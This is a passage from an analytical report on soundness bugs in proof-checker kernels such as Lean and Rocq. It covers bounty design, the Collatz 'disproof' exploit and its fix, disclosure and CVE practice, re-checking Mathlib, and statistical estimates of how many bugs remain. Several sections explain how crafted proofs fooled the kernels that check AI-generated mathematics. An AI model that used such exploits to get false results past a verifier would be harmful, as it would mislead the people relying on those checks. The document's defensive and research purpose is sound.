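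Under these rules, Kumar's bug would qualify and Hulin's would not, because it needs the attacker's code in the kernel's process. The string fault would not qualify either, since it needs an extra axiom. Trail of Bits itself says that it is not a kernel soundness issue. But an organiser who pays nothing for such findings may never hear about them. A payment scale might look like this:

| Finding | Share of the prize |
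|---|---|
| Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accept one exported proof of False | 100% |
| Only Lean's kernel accepts it | 70% |
| Only nanoda accepts it | 30% |
| False, but only with the attacker's code in the kernel's process | 5% |
| A wrong acceptance that nobody has extended to False | 2% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the shares for single-checker bugs should add up to the full prize. If the organiser paid only for proofs of False that both checkers accept, someone who found a bug in one would have a reason to keep it secret while looking for a bug in the other. With the scale above, they lose nothing by reporting each bug as they find it.

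Paying automatically whenever Lean checkers disagree would be a mistake, because they also disagree about valid proofs. For example, Lean4lean's rejection of the fluid-equation proof would have earned a payment. Hydra, a bounty scheme for programs on blockchains, uses a similar rule. *SMACS* (2020) explains that Hydra runs several independently written versions of a program, and if their outputs differ, it stops and pays a bounty.

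Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* gives a test for duplicates: "does the same fix kill it?" The contest handles submissions one at a time. An AI agent confirms the disagreement, finds its cause and merges a fix. Later submissions run against the fixed version, so a variant of a fixed bug no longer works and earns nothing. This requires fast fixes, and the number of findings depends on how thorough the fixes are. For example, the OpenAI agent's two cache exploits would count as one finding because a single fix stopped both, but they might have counted as two if the fix had been narrower.

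Anyone who sees a submission before the organiser records it could submit a copy as their own. Adam Kurkiewicz suggested in Fomin's thread that hunters first publish a hash of their proof, which fixes the date without revealing the contents. The rules should also distinguish between finding a bug and reporting it. According to de Moura's postmortem, quoted by skybrian, Kumar published his Collatz "disproof" on 25 July, and Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported it three days later. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report. A bounty that paid only for private reports would have given Kumar a reason to contact the developers first, though he also had a reason to go public, since he used the bug in the launch of his company, as *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes.

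### When an attempt is worth the cost

A hunter who cares only about the money will try if

```
chance of success × prize > cost of the attempt
```

If the prize is $100,000 and a serious attempt costs $5,000 in time and computing, the hunter should stop once the chance of success falls below 5%. The break-even chance for other amounts is:

| Cost of an attempt | $10,000 prize | $100,000 prize | $1,000,000 prize |
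|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| $500 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The threshold is higher if other people are also looking. Kyle Miller objected in Khoriaty's thread that a bounty puts all the uncertainty on the people doing the work, because only the first to finish gets paid. If a hunter expects to lose the race half the time, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%.

Suppose a kernel has a bug that each serious attempt would find with probability 3%. Hunters who estimate this correctly won't try for the $100,000 prize, so it stays unclaimed. But 20 independent attempts would have had a 46% chance of finding the bug. The unclaimed prize shows only that the hunters didn't think an attempt was worthwhile.

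Hunters can also misjudge their chances. Kumar's bug was in every version of Lean 4 until 4.32.2 fixed it, and for most of that time hardly anyone would have bet $5,000 on finding it. Others may judge their chances correctly but be unable to afford the risk. A $5,000 attempt with a 10% chance of winning $100,000 returns $10,000 on average, but someone who makes ten such attempts still has a 35% chance of losing the whole $50,000, a loss that a company can absorb more easily than a graduate student can.

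An unclaimed prize is better evidence of soundness if the organiser knows how many people tried. The organiser could pay a small fee for a log of a failed search, like the one sketched earlier. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes adding artificial bugs to a bounty system to make it more effective. In a contest for a proof checker, planted bugs would also show whether anyone was looking. If nobody claims an easy one, the lack of reports about real bugs is only weak evidence that there are none. Planting a bug in a public kernel is awkward, however, because hunters can find it immediately by comparing the contest version with the original.

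### Who responds to a larger prize

The best evidence on larger rewards comes from Google, which raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. The programme received three more bugs a month in its most sensitive category. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards saw no significant increase.

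The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. People already in the programme also moved to the more valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional bug hunters respond to money, but people who come across a bug while using a product mostly don't.

The number of serious bugs found in the most sensitive category rose as soon as the rewards did, although finding such a bug can take months. A 1% rise in payment brought an estimated 7% more bugs in that category, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 32%. The total number of bugs found rose by 37%, but the study could not show that the rewards caused this.

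If this carries over to proof kernels, a large prize would attract a few specialists who now work on other software, but it would do little to increase reports from Lean users who notice something odd. Higher rewards may also turn up fewer extra bugs in a kernel than in Google's systems, because a kernel is much smaller and people may run out of bugs they can find.

### The price of a hidden bug

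A dishonest hunter compares the bounty with what they could earn by exploiting the bug. Zero-knowledge verifiers, which check cryptographic proofs, give some idea of the amounts. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* reports two exploits of verifiers whose setup had skipped the last step. Friendly hackers took about $1.5 million from one, and the other lost 5 ether. Axiom reports that its AI auditor forged a proof accepted by the verifiers of a system with $400 million in user assets. The assets were not at risk, because only an authorised prover could submit proofs.

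If a thief has a 20% chance of getting away with $1.5 million, the theft is worth $300,000 on average, before counting the risk of prison. A $100,000 bounty won't persuade somebody willing to take that risk to report the bug instead. But it can still get an honest hunter to find the bug first.

A bug in Lean's kernel is probably worth less than that today, but its value rises with every prize that depends on the kernel. For example, the Ethereum Foundation's *better.codes challenge* (2026) invites people to use their AI agents on an open problem about error-correcting codes, and Lean's kernel checks each improvement on the leaderboard. If 200 theorem prizes of $1,000 each depend on the same checker, someone with a proof of False could collect all $200,000, so a separate bounty of $100,000 for False would be too small. Bolton Bailey proposed delaying all payments by about a week and freezing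 the funds if anyone proves False in that time.

Requiring two checkers lowers the value of keeping a bug hidden. A bug in nanoda alone is useless for claiming a theorem prize if the proof must also pass the official kernel, but under the scale above it would earn 30% of the bounty. Hydra has the same appeal, and *Empirical Vulnerability Analysis of Automated Smart Contracts Security Testing on Blockchains* (2018) summarises its designers' conclusion that it greatly strengthens rational attackers' incentive to disclose bugs. The incentive disappears if one bug affects both checkers.

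### Cheap attempts and bad reports

AI agents reduce the cost of an attempt. If that cost falls from $5,000 to $500, a $100,000 prize is worth trying for at a 0.5% chance of success instead of 5%, so many more people should try. If they do, an unclaimed prize becomes better evidence that the checker is sound.

AI also makes bad reports easy to produce. Daniel Stenberg closed the bounty for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, in January 2026. He told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. The project also received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, and each took longer to check. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google's explanation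 that the "vast majority" of a rising number of automated submissions were invalid. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that Intel also suspended a bounty, which paid up to $100,000 per flaw, although Intel did not confirm that AI reports were the reason.

A bounty on False should cope much better with bad submissions, because the checker can reject them without taking up anyone's time. The organiser still pays for computing, and should accept only exported proofs to keep hostile code out. The lower rows of the payment scale are more vulnerable to reports like "This missing check looks dangerous", the kind that overwhelmed curl. For these rows, the organiser should require a file that the checker wrongly accepts and a short explanation of why the proof is invalid, and ignore reports that lack either.

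### Who pays, and how much at first

The obvious sponsors are companies that use Lean to check the output of their AI models. One of them, Harmonic, announced a $300,000 donation to the Lean FRO in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. A sponsor giving that much could afford a single $100,000 prize. But if Rocq had offered $100,000 for each separate break in March 2026, Stérin's seven proofs of False could have cost up to $700,000.

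It therefore makes sense to start with a small prize and raise it when claims become rare, but somebody with a working exploit may then wait for the next increase. With a $100,000 prize that rises by $5,000 a month, waiting a month pays if the chance of losing the claim in that time is below about 4.8%. The sponsor can discourage waiting by raising the prize in small steps. AI agents also make waiting riskier, because they make it more likely that someone else will find the same bug first.

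## Reporting a break, fixing it and re-checking existing proofs

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, when the conjecture was still open, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository that appeared to refute it. He had made the proof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` and relied on no axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

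Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel, reduced it to a small proof of False and opened a public issue. According to Leo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes, the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. Lean 4.32.2, which contains the fix, is dated the same day as Gopinathan's report.

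### An argument the kernel never looked at

Kumar's exploit used a nested inductive type, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. A tree whose nodes hold lists of trees is the usual example. To check such a type, the kernel makes a private copy of the list type, specialised to trees, and then checks the tree type and the copy together. Here is a simplified version of the trick:

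```
inductive Box (α : Type) (b : Bool) where
  | empty : Box α b
  | full  : α → Box α b

inductive E (w : W) where
  | mk : Box (E w) (junk w) → E w
```

`Box` has a parameter `b`, but neither constructor stores it or anything that depends on it. De Moura calls such a parameter a phantom. When the kernel checks `E`, it replaces `Box (E w) (junk w)` with a specialised copy, whose constructors are `empty : BoxE w` and `full : E w → BoxE w`. The copy doesn't contain `junk w`, and the kernel checked only the copy, so an attacker could write anything in place of `junk w`.

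Kumar's file put a malformed projection there. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the term reads a field of a structure `C` from a value of an unrelated structure `W`. After accepting a declaration, the kernel treats everything in it as well typed. The exploit could therefore use a value of one type as a value of another, which was enough to prove False. Lean's front end would have rejected the term, so Kumar's proof used a metaprogram to send the declaration straight to the kernel.

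Nanoda did check this argument, but older versions had a different fault. A projection records the name of the structure it reads from, and these versions did not verify that name, so they accepted the term that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported the problem, and the nanoda project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug.

Other checks would not have helped. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Brossard built a separate exploit that proves 0 = 1, and leanchecker accepted it even with the strictest kernel checking switched on. He concluded that an independent checker had not been enough protection, but De Moura concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date. De Moura is right about the current versions, but a user who had installed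 nanoda two weeks earlier was not protected against this file, despite having two checkers.

### The audit that followed

Lean 4.33.0 came out on 10 August, thirteen days after the report. The Lean Language Reference lists twelve changes to the kernel, two of which the developers had already released in July.

| Change to the kernel | Soundness bug? | Affected users of comparator? |
|---|---|---|
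| Check arguments for phantom parameters (Kumar's bug) | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise universe levels that may simplify to `Prop` | Yes | Yes |
| Reject free variables in opaque values (Hulin's bug) | Yes | No |
| Reject names containing `_nested`, which could clash with the kernel's own | Yes | No |
| Fix a fault in the module system | Yes | No |
| Add more checks against free variables | Possibly | No |
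| Check universe parameters in recursive definitions | Not known to be one | Not stated |
| Simplify more universe levels in inductive types | No | No |
| Harden the code for nested types | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compare structure names when comparing projections | Hardening | Not stated |
| Check more internal invariants | Hardening | Not stated |
| Check the types of local variables sooner | Hardening | Not stated |

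"Yes" in the last column applies to people who use comparator without an outside checker. Two of the five confirmed bugs affected them, so an exported proof could exploit at least one other bug besides Kumar's.

The audit was quick, but it missed both of the kernel faults that OpenAI reported in August. Version 4.33.0 still had them, and the developers released 4.33.1 eleven days later.

### A procedure for the next one

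The Collatz case suggests the following order of work:

1. Reduce the exploit to the smallest file that still proves False.
2. Run that file on the current release of every checker, and record which ones accept it.
3. Decide whether to tell the developers privately or in public.
4. Fix the underlying fault, since blocking one exploit may leave others open.
5. Add the file to a test suite that the authors of other checkers can run.
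6. Look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and in programs that copied the code.
7. Publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and setups, and explains which old proofs need another check.

Reducing an exploit to a small proof of False makes the later steps easier. Kumar's bug had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture, so a small proof of False can leave out the number theory. Brossard also packaged his exploit with a specific version of Lean, so that anyone could reproduce it with two commands.

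However, Brossard did not test the current version. In his notice of 2 August to oss-security, a mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software, he gave 4.31.0 as the last affected stable release and warned that no stable release had the fix. The fixed version, 4.32.2, had come out five days earlier, according to Lean's notes. Versions 4.32.0 and 4.32.1 also had the bug, so the notice could have led users of either to think they were safe.

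### Regression tests and relatives of the bug

A regression test is an input that developers keep after fixing a bug, to catch the bug if it returns. For Kumar's bug, the Lean Kernel Arena has a text file of about 1,100 lines. According to its description, the payload is the malformed projection, and the property under test is that the checker examines the unused argument. Lean 4.28.0 accepts the file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, the entry for version 4.35.0, shows that this kernel rejects it in about 36 milliseconds, so running the test on every release adds almost no time.

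The test is still catching mistakes. In late November, one of the 36 entries in the Lean Kernel Arena, metalean-fast, accepted the file.

It also helps to pair each invalid file with a similar valid one. Otherwise, a developer could pass this test by rejecting every nested type with a phantom parameter, which would be a completeness bug. The arena already has such pairs for some features. For example, `nat-lit-add` is a valid proof about adding numerals, and `nat-lit-add-bad` is an invalid one.

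Arthur Adjedj found a problem related to Kumar's bug while the fix was under review. Suppose the constructor of `E w` contains a nested `E` applied to some fixed value instead of to `w`. The fixed value has the right type, so the new type check accepts it, but the kernel's construction relies on the parameter staying the same. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, nobody is known to have derived False from this. If the outer type actually stored a value of the nested type, the positivity check would already reject it. Lean 4.33.1 fixed the problem anyway. Nanoda still accepted the test file in November, which is allowed because the test has no expected answer.

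Another related bug came from a copy of faulty code. In August, Lean's developers fixed the kernel function that decides whether something is a proposition, which had been treating a stuck computation as a "no". They also list a separate change to the code that handles inductive types, which contained its own copy of the old function. Someone had already noted in a comment in the same file that this code should call the function instead. After fixing a function, it is therefore worth searching the source for copies of its body.

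The same fault shows why the fix should go beyond the first exploit. One exploit used a projection to read a field out of a proposition. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* describes another that uses no projection. Proof irrelevance makes two values equal, although one contains the empty type and the other contains a type with one element, and the exploit uses this equality to put a value in the empty type. Correcting the function stopped both exploits, while a stricter rule for projections would have stopped only the first.

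### Reporting in public or under embargo

Under an embargo, the finder tells the developers privately and everyone involved stays silent until a fix is ready. Brossard noted that the Lean project had no security policy file and had not enabled GitHub's private reporting, so finders had no obvious private channel. This made little difference in the Collatz case. Kumar's exploit had already been public for three days, so the main news in Gopinathan's report was that it was an exploit.

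There are good reasons to report kernel bugs openly. Developers of other checkers need the details, since they may have copied the fault, and a private warning that reached all of them would be hard to keep secret. Lean's source is also public, so the fix reveals roughly where the bug was. Finally, users can often repair the damage from a kernel bug, unlike the damage from stolen data, by checking their stored proofs again with a patched kernel.

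That argument fails when someone acts on a verdict immediately. A sponsor may already have paid a bounty for a theorem, or a company may have installed the "verified" firmware. These users would benefit from a few days' private notice, especially for a bug that works on exported proofs.

Public reports may also help attackers. Kumar's AI model may have seen the report of the nanoda bug and quickly turned it into part of an exploit. Breitner suggested another explanation for the timing, that models had recently become strong enough to find this bug on their own. If he is right, keeping the report private would have given little protection, because other people's models could find the bug too.

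Open reporting is harder to justify for Rocq, because its fixes did not arrive within an hour. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), published on 24 August, explains how to turn the universe-checking fault into a proof of False and states that no fix is available. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another bug, for which a fix had been proposed but not merged. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* links to a public exploit for that second bug. An attacker could use the explanation or the exploit, but Rocq users could also use them to work out which proofs to distrust.

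Open reporting seems right for faults in a kernel's logic, as long as the developers can fix them within days. If the exploit works on exported proofs, the finder could first give the developers of the main checkers two or three days' notice. Memory corruption in the runtime calls for a normal embargo, because it can also expose ordinary Lean programs to attack.

### CVE entries and older lists

A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which companies use to check whether they are running vulnerable software. VulnCheck, a security company that issues CVE numbers, published a CVE for each of the two Lean bugs fixed in July.

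| | CVE-2026-72844 | CVE-2026-72711 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Kumar's | Hulin's |
| Fix, according to Lean | 4.32.2, 28 July | 4.32.1, 22 July |
| Fix, according to the CVE entry | 4.32.2 | 4.32.2 |
| Entry published | 20 August | 24 August |
| Severity | 6.8, medium | 6.8, medium |
| Affects comparator without an outside checker? | Yes | No |

The last row, from Lean's release notes, matters most to people who check untrusted proofs. The CVE scores don't reflect the difference. Brossard had rated Kumar's bug 7.1, or "high", on an older scale, because he counted the harm to other systems that rely on Lean's proofs. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had not yet given a score in its own entry, *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*.

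VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* could also mislead readers about Kumar's bug. It states that an attacker has to run a metaprogram in the Lean process. Kumar made the bad declaration that way, but the arena's test is a plain text file, and a vulnerable kernel accepts it without running any metaprogram. The entry's title describes the payload, a malformed projection. Lean's fix only sends the neglected argument through the ordinary type check, which was enough to reject that projection. The entry does correct Brossard, who had listed a hash collision as part of the root cause when it was only a technique for getting past the kernel's caches.

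OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) explains Hulin's bug better than Lean's release notes do. A metaprogram gets the kernel to create a temporary variable of type False and cache its type. The cache entry remains after the variable goes out of scope. When the metaprogram submits the variable as the value of an opaque declaration, the kernel finds its type in the cache and accepts the variable as a proof of False. OSV's list of affected versions is less reliable. It includes several Lean 3 releases but skips everything between 4.12.0-rc1 and 4.32.0-rc1. A scanner that used this list instead of the version range beside it would miss 4.31.0.

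Most of this activity seems to come from outside the Lean and Rocq projects. VulnCheck issued the numbers and credits Brossard on both Lean entries. Its *Rocq Prover before Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* credits him and Stérin, and concerns a bug that Rocq had fixed in March.

Rocq's older practice was to discuss bugs on a public tracker and collect the critical ones in a single file. That file is more useful than a set of CVE entries for understanding the system's history. Isabelle appears to have no comparable list. Users learned of its faults from the mailing list and from research papers, such as the one on circular definitions that contestants later exploited in Munich. The Isabelle developers openly acknowledge such faults. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson discusses the Collatz case and concedes that, for all he knows, someone will find "a new and monstrous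 bug" in Isabelle tomorrow.

A CVE reaches people who never read a proof assistant's tracker. Red Hat's bug database had a ticket for one of the Rocq entries on 24 August, thirteen minutes after the two entries from OSV appeared. But a CVE mainly helps people find out whether their installed checker is vulnerable. Upgrading protects them from new proofs that exploit the bug, but it doesn't re-check proofs that the old version accepted.

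### Which proofs to check again

A stored proof needs rechecking if a faulty version of the checker accepted it, the fault could have affected that kind of input, and no sound checker has checked it since. Applying this rule requires a record of which checker, version and settings were used. If that record is missing, it is safer to assume that the proof needs rechecking.

For Kumar's bug, the rule covers proofs from untrusted authors that only the vulnerable versions had accepted. An honest author's proof, written as ordinary source code, is very unlikely to be affected, because the front end rejects the bad argument. Hulin's bug does not affect proofs that comparator accepted. But an honest author's calculation could accidentally trigger the faults in old versions of the GMP arithmetic library, so proofs that involve very large numbers are worth re-checking, whoever wrote them.

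Brossard was also concerned about certification. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that the product matches its specification. If a manufacturer had checked its proof with Lean, the proof would be in doubt until somebody re-checked it with a patched kernel. Brossard did not name a certified product that depends on Lean.

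To find uses of the faulty feature, it is easier to search an exported proof than the source code, because the export includes everything that the author left implicit. For Kumar's bug, the search would be roughly this:

```
for each constructor argument of the form  T a₁ ... aₙ
    in which some aᵢ mentions the type being defined:
  for each aⱼ that T's constructors never use:
    check that aⱼ has the type that T expects
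```

If a patched kernel is available, running it on the whole library is simpler and safer than searching the library with a script, which can have bugs too. Searching is more useful when there is no fix. For example, Rocq users could look for modules that switch off universe checking and examine by hand whatever depends on them.

A proof can fail a re-check even if the theorem is true and the old proof didn't exploit a bug. For example, Lean 4.33.1 also rejects numbers that take up more than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. The user should find the first declaration that fails, work out why, and then look at the theorems that depend on it.

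### What it costs to re-check Mathlib

The export of Mathlib in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* is 5.9 GB of text, or 112 million lines. The official kernel checks it in 34 minutes using 9.9 GB of memory, and nano-lean checks it in about one minute using 5.0 GB.

The arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, assuming six billion a second, so actual run times will differ. They don't include the time to build or export Mathlib. The official kernel would take another 9.4 minutes to check CSLib, a computer science library, and 11.2 minutes to check the proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

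At this speed, there is little reason not to re-check the current library after every soundness fix. The official kernel would take about 56 hours to check 100 archived versions of Mathlib. Producing the exports would probably take more work, because each archived version needs the version of Lean it was written for. The patched kernel can then read these exports. For example, the arena's test for Kumar's bug is an export from Lean 4.29.1.

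Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejects the arena's invalid proofs, including those based on the exploits of July and August, and still accepts all of Mathlib. It therefore seems that nothing in this copy of Mathlib relied on those bugs.

### Whether a published theorem has ever fallen

There appears to be no documented case of a kernel soundness bug leading people to accept a published theorem that later turned out to be false or unproved. The Collatz "disproof" came closest to public attention, but it was an exploit from the start, and Gopinathan exposed it in three days. DeepSeek did publish benchmark solutions that turned out to be invalid, but the kernel had never received those proofs.

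The record is incomplete, however, because when an upgrade breaks a proof written in good faith, its author usually repairs it and carries on without finding out whether the old version relied on a bug. Many formalisations also stop compiling when their authors stop maintaining them, and nobody seems to have systematically re-checked these older proofs after each soundness fix.

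## Estimating how many soundness bugs remain

Re-checking old proofs deals only with bugs that somebody has already found. Estimates of how many remain usually start from how often people have found bugs so far.

### The discovery records

In January 2026 Lawrence Paulson estimated Isabelle's rate at about one soundness bug a decade. Rocq's rate before 2026 was roughly one a year. Carneiro (2024) reports none in the Lean 3 kernel over its whole release history, from about 2017 to 2023. Lean 4 had some early on, including the arithmetic bug of 2022, but there seems to be no official count for the years before July 2026.

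From then on, Lean's release notes make counting easier. The developers fixed Patrick Hulin's bug on 22 July and Ramana Kumar's on 28 July. Version 4.33.0 fixed three more confirmed soundness bugs on 10 August, and version 4.33.1 closed another three routes to False on 21 August. That makes eight fixes in 30 days. Adding up the fixes listed in the release notes gives 13, because the notes for 4.33.0 and 4.34.0 repeat earlier ones.

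| System and period | Bugs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle, up to January 2026 | No public list | About 1 a decade |
| Rocq before 2026, rough figure | | About 1 a year |
| Rocq, developers' list, 2004–2024 | 56 entries | 2.8 a year |
| Rocq, Stérin's AI agents, March 2026 | 7 | 7 in about 72 hours |
| Lean 3, about 2017–2023 | None reported | |
| Lean 4 before July 2026 | Several | Unknown |
| Lean 4, 22 July–21 August 2026 | 8 | 8 in 30 days |

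The two Rocq figures before 2026 differ mainly because they count different things. Coq's list covers the fast conversion machines, library axioms and the separate checker, and it includes one bug that never reached a released version.

Lean's count for the summer is just as flexible:

| What counts as a soundness bug | Total |
|---|---|
| Confirmed and possible faults, including those in the GMP library | 10 |
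| Confirmed routes to False | 8 |
| The same, without the counter overflow in the runtime | 7 |
| Only those that an exported proof can exploit | At least 4 |

None of these rows includes Hanson's malformed number or the string fault behind Trail of Bits' "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even with an agreed definition, people can count the same faults differently. Cai and colleagues report three bugs that let a certificate make Linux's BCF checker read through a null pointer. The faulty reads occur at seven places in the code, so another team might have reported seven bugs.

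The dates of security advisories can also mislead. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* covers versions up to 9.2.0 (2026), but the fault was already on the list shipped with version 8.20 in 2024. A plot of Rocq's bugs by advisory date would show a burst in 2026 made up partly of bugs that were already known.

The number of people who look for bugs probably matters more than any of this. Gaëtan Gilbert, Pierre-Marie Pédrot, Maxime Dénès and Guillaume Melquiond found, or helped find, at least 36 of the 56 bugs on Coq's list. Without their work, the list would be much shorter, but more bugs would remain in the kernel.

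No public list supports Isabelle's low figure, so it depends on what people remember and what they regard as a soundness bug. In the mailing-list thread started by Schmalz, a participant called Mark wrote that most, perhaps all, HOL systems (a family that includes HOL Light and Isabelle's main logic) had at some stage had errors in tricky operations such as substitution. This doesn't contradict Paulson's figure, but nobody could check either statement by counting listed bugs.

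### What Coq 8.4 turned out to contain

Coq's list gives the affected versions for most bugs, so one can count the bugs in an old release that nobody knew about at the time. At least 15 bugs in version 8.4, released in 2012, came to light over the following decade. The developers did not fix one of them until version 8.17, and three are still listed as unfixed in the 2024 list.

Stérin's agents have since added another bug to the count, because VulnCheck lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected by one of the guard-checker faults they found. So at least 16 bugs remained in 2012, and that count may rise again.

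This method gives a minimum with hardly any assumptions, but only years later. The estimators below try to give an answer now.

### The rule of three

Suppose a checker handles n test inputs without a failure, and each input had the same probability p of causing one. If the inputs are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

```
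(1 − p)^n = 0.05      so      p ≈ 3/n
```

If a checker has no failures in n tests, its failure probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The verified checker Keel had no failures on about 64 million mutated certificates, so its limit is about 5 in 100 million.

The limit is small, but the whole campaign took only about eight worker-hours. If the true probability were at the limit, a second campaign of the same size would have a 95% chance of causing a failure.

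The real limit is also looser than the one the formula gives. All 64 million certificates came from about 1,700 originals, so many were closely related and provide less evidence than independent inputs would. The result also covers only crashes and similar faults, not wrong acceptances.

The rule also works for time. If no soundness bugs are found in T years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T bugs a year. Lean 3's six years without a soundness bug are compatible with any rate up to one bug every two years. That upper limit is five times Isabelle's rate, so Lean 3's record doesn't show that its kernel was better than Isabelle's.

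Stérin's agents found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel. Even if they had spent all 72 hours on it, which they didn't, the upper limit on their rate of finding such bugs would be 3/72 per hour, or one for every 24 hours of computing. At least three of the bugs that the developers fixed that summer go back to version 4.28.0 or earlier. Their discovery is consistent with the limit that could have been calculated in March.

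### The Good–Turing estimate

A fuzzer that finds no failures still sees a lot of behaviour, and the Good–Turing estimate makes use of it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Sort everything the fuzzer has seen into kinds, and count the kinds that appeared exactly once. If there are f₁ of them after n inputs, then

```
chance that the next input shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n
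```

If many kinds of behavior have appeared only once in testing, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. For example, suppose a fuzzer sends a kernel 10 million mutated proofs. Together they reach 2,000 branches of the kernel's code, five of which were reached by only one proof. The chance that the next proof reaches a new branch is about 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million.

Marcel Böhme brought this method to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), which treats program behaviours the way an ecologist treats species. If every undiscovered bug involves behaviour that the fuzzer hasn't seen, f₁/n is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug. It doesn't measure how many bugs there are.

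Like the rule of three, the formula assumes that all the inputs come from one unchanging source. A fuzzer that learns from coverage breaks this assumption because it gets better at reaching any particular bug as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators then greatly underestimate the risk. Someone who trusted them might stop a fuzzer that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

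If the kinds are branches, the upper limit on the chance of a bug doesn't cover missing checks, because an input that exploits a missing check may reach no new code. A tester could use finer kinds, such as combinations of language features, but many more of those will appear only once, which will raise the estimate. The tester has to choose the kinds before fuzzing, because choosing them afterward would make it possible to get almost any estimate.

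### The Goel–Okumoto curve

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed a model in 1979 that does give a number of bugs. It assumes that a program starts with about *a* bugs, and that each hour of testing finds any remaining bug with the same small probability *b*. The developers fix each bug at once and add no new ones. The expected number found after t hours is

```
found(t) = a · (1 − e^(−bt))
left(t)  = a · e^(−bt)
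```

Discoveries come quickly at first and then tail off, and the shape of the tail shows how many are left.

Suppose a hunt finds 12 bugs in its first 100 hours and 6 in the next 100. The rate has halved, so the model predicts 3 in the following 100 hours, then 1.5, and so on. The total comes to 24, and the hunt has already found 18, so about 6 remain.

The estimate is very sensitive to the number of bugs found in the second period. If the hunt had found 9 bugs in that period instead of 6, the same calculation would give 48 bugs in total, with 27 remaining. If it had found 12 in both periods, the estimate would be infinite, because there would be no decline to extrapolate.

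Lean's developers released fixes for five soundness bugs between 22 July and 10 August 2026, and for three more in the next 11 days. The rate rose slightly, so the model gives no finite total. No new bugs came to light over the following 24 days, since The Lean Language Reference lists only the same three routes to False for version 4.34.0. Perhaps people had found all the bugs they could, or perhaps OpenAI's audit had ended. We can't tell which from the dates, and they are the dates of fixes rather than discoveries.

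### Capture–recapture

Two bug hunters can estimate how many soundness bugs a checker has by searching the same version separately and then comparing lists. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Say one hunter finds 7 bugs and the other finds 5, with 2 in common. (These numbers are invented too.) The second hunter found 2 of the first hunter's 7. If that share holds for all the bugs, the second hunter's 5 are two sevenths of the total:

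```
total ≈ 7 × 5 / 2               = 17.5
total ≈ (8 × 6) / (2 + 1) − 1   = 15      (Chapman's correction)
```

The plain formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and Douglas Chapman's 1951 version corrects for that. The hunters found 10 different bugs between them, so about 5 to 7 remain.

With so few bugs, the margin of error is wide. The usual approximation gives a 95% range up to about 24 bugs. One more match would have reduced Chapman's estimate from 15 to 11, and one fewer would have raised it to 23.

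The BCF checker is a real example. Fuzzing found 7 of its 13 known bugs, including rediscoveries, and other methods found 11, so both found 5 of the same bugs. Both formulas give about 15 bugs in total, which leaves 2 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low because the methods weren't independent. The same people used all of them, and some bugs are easy to find by any method. Easy bugs appear on both lists, and the larger overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

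For proof kernels, the main obstacle is that hardly anyone records which bugs were found independently by more than one hunter. Developers fix a bug once it's reported, so nobody can find it again in the current version. Bounties make this worse because they usually reject duplicates. To use the method, the organiser has to freeze one version, keep the hunters' lists separate until the end and record every duplicate. This is easy with AI agents, because a second team can start from scratch on the same frozen copy. The two teams should run on different models, though, or they'll tend to find the same bugs.

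### Hours of searching instead of years

Rocq would be expected to produce about one soundness bug a year. Stérin's agents found seven in about 72 hours, a rate of about 850 a year. Their rate on Rocq alone was even higher, because they spent part of those 72 hours on three Lean kernels.

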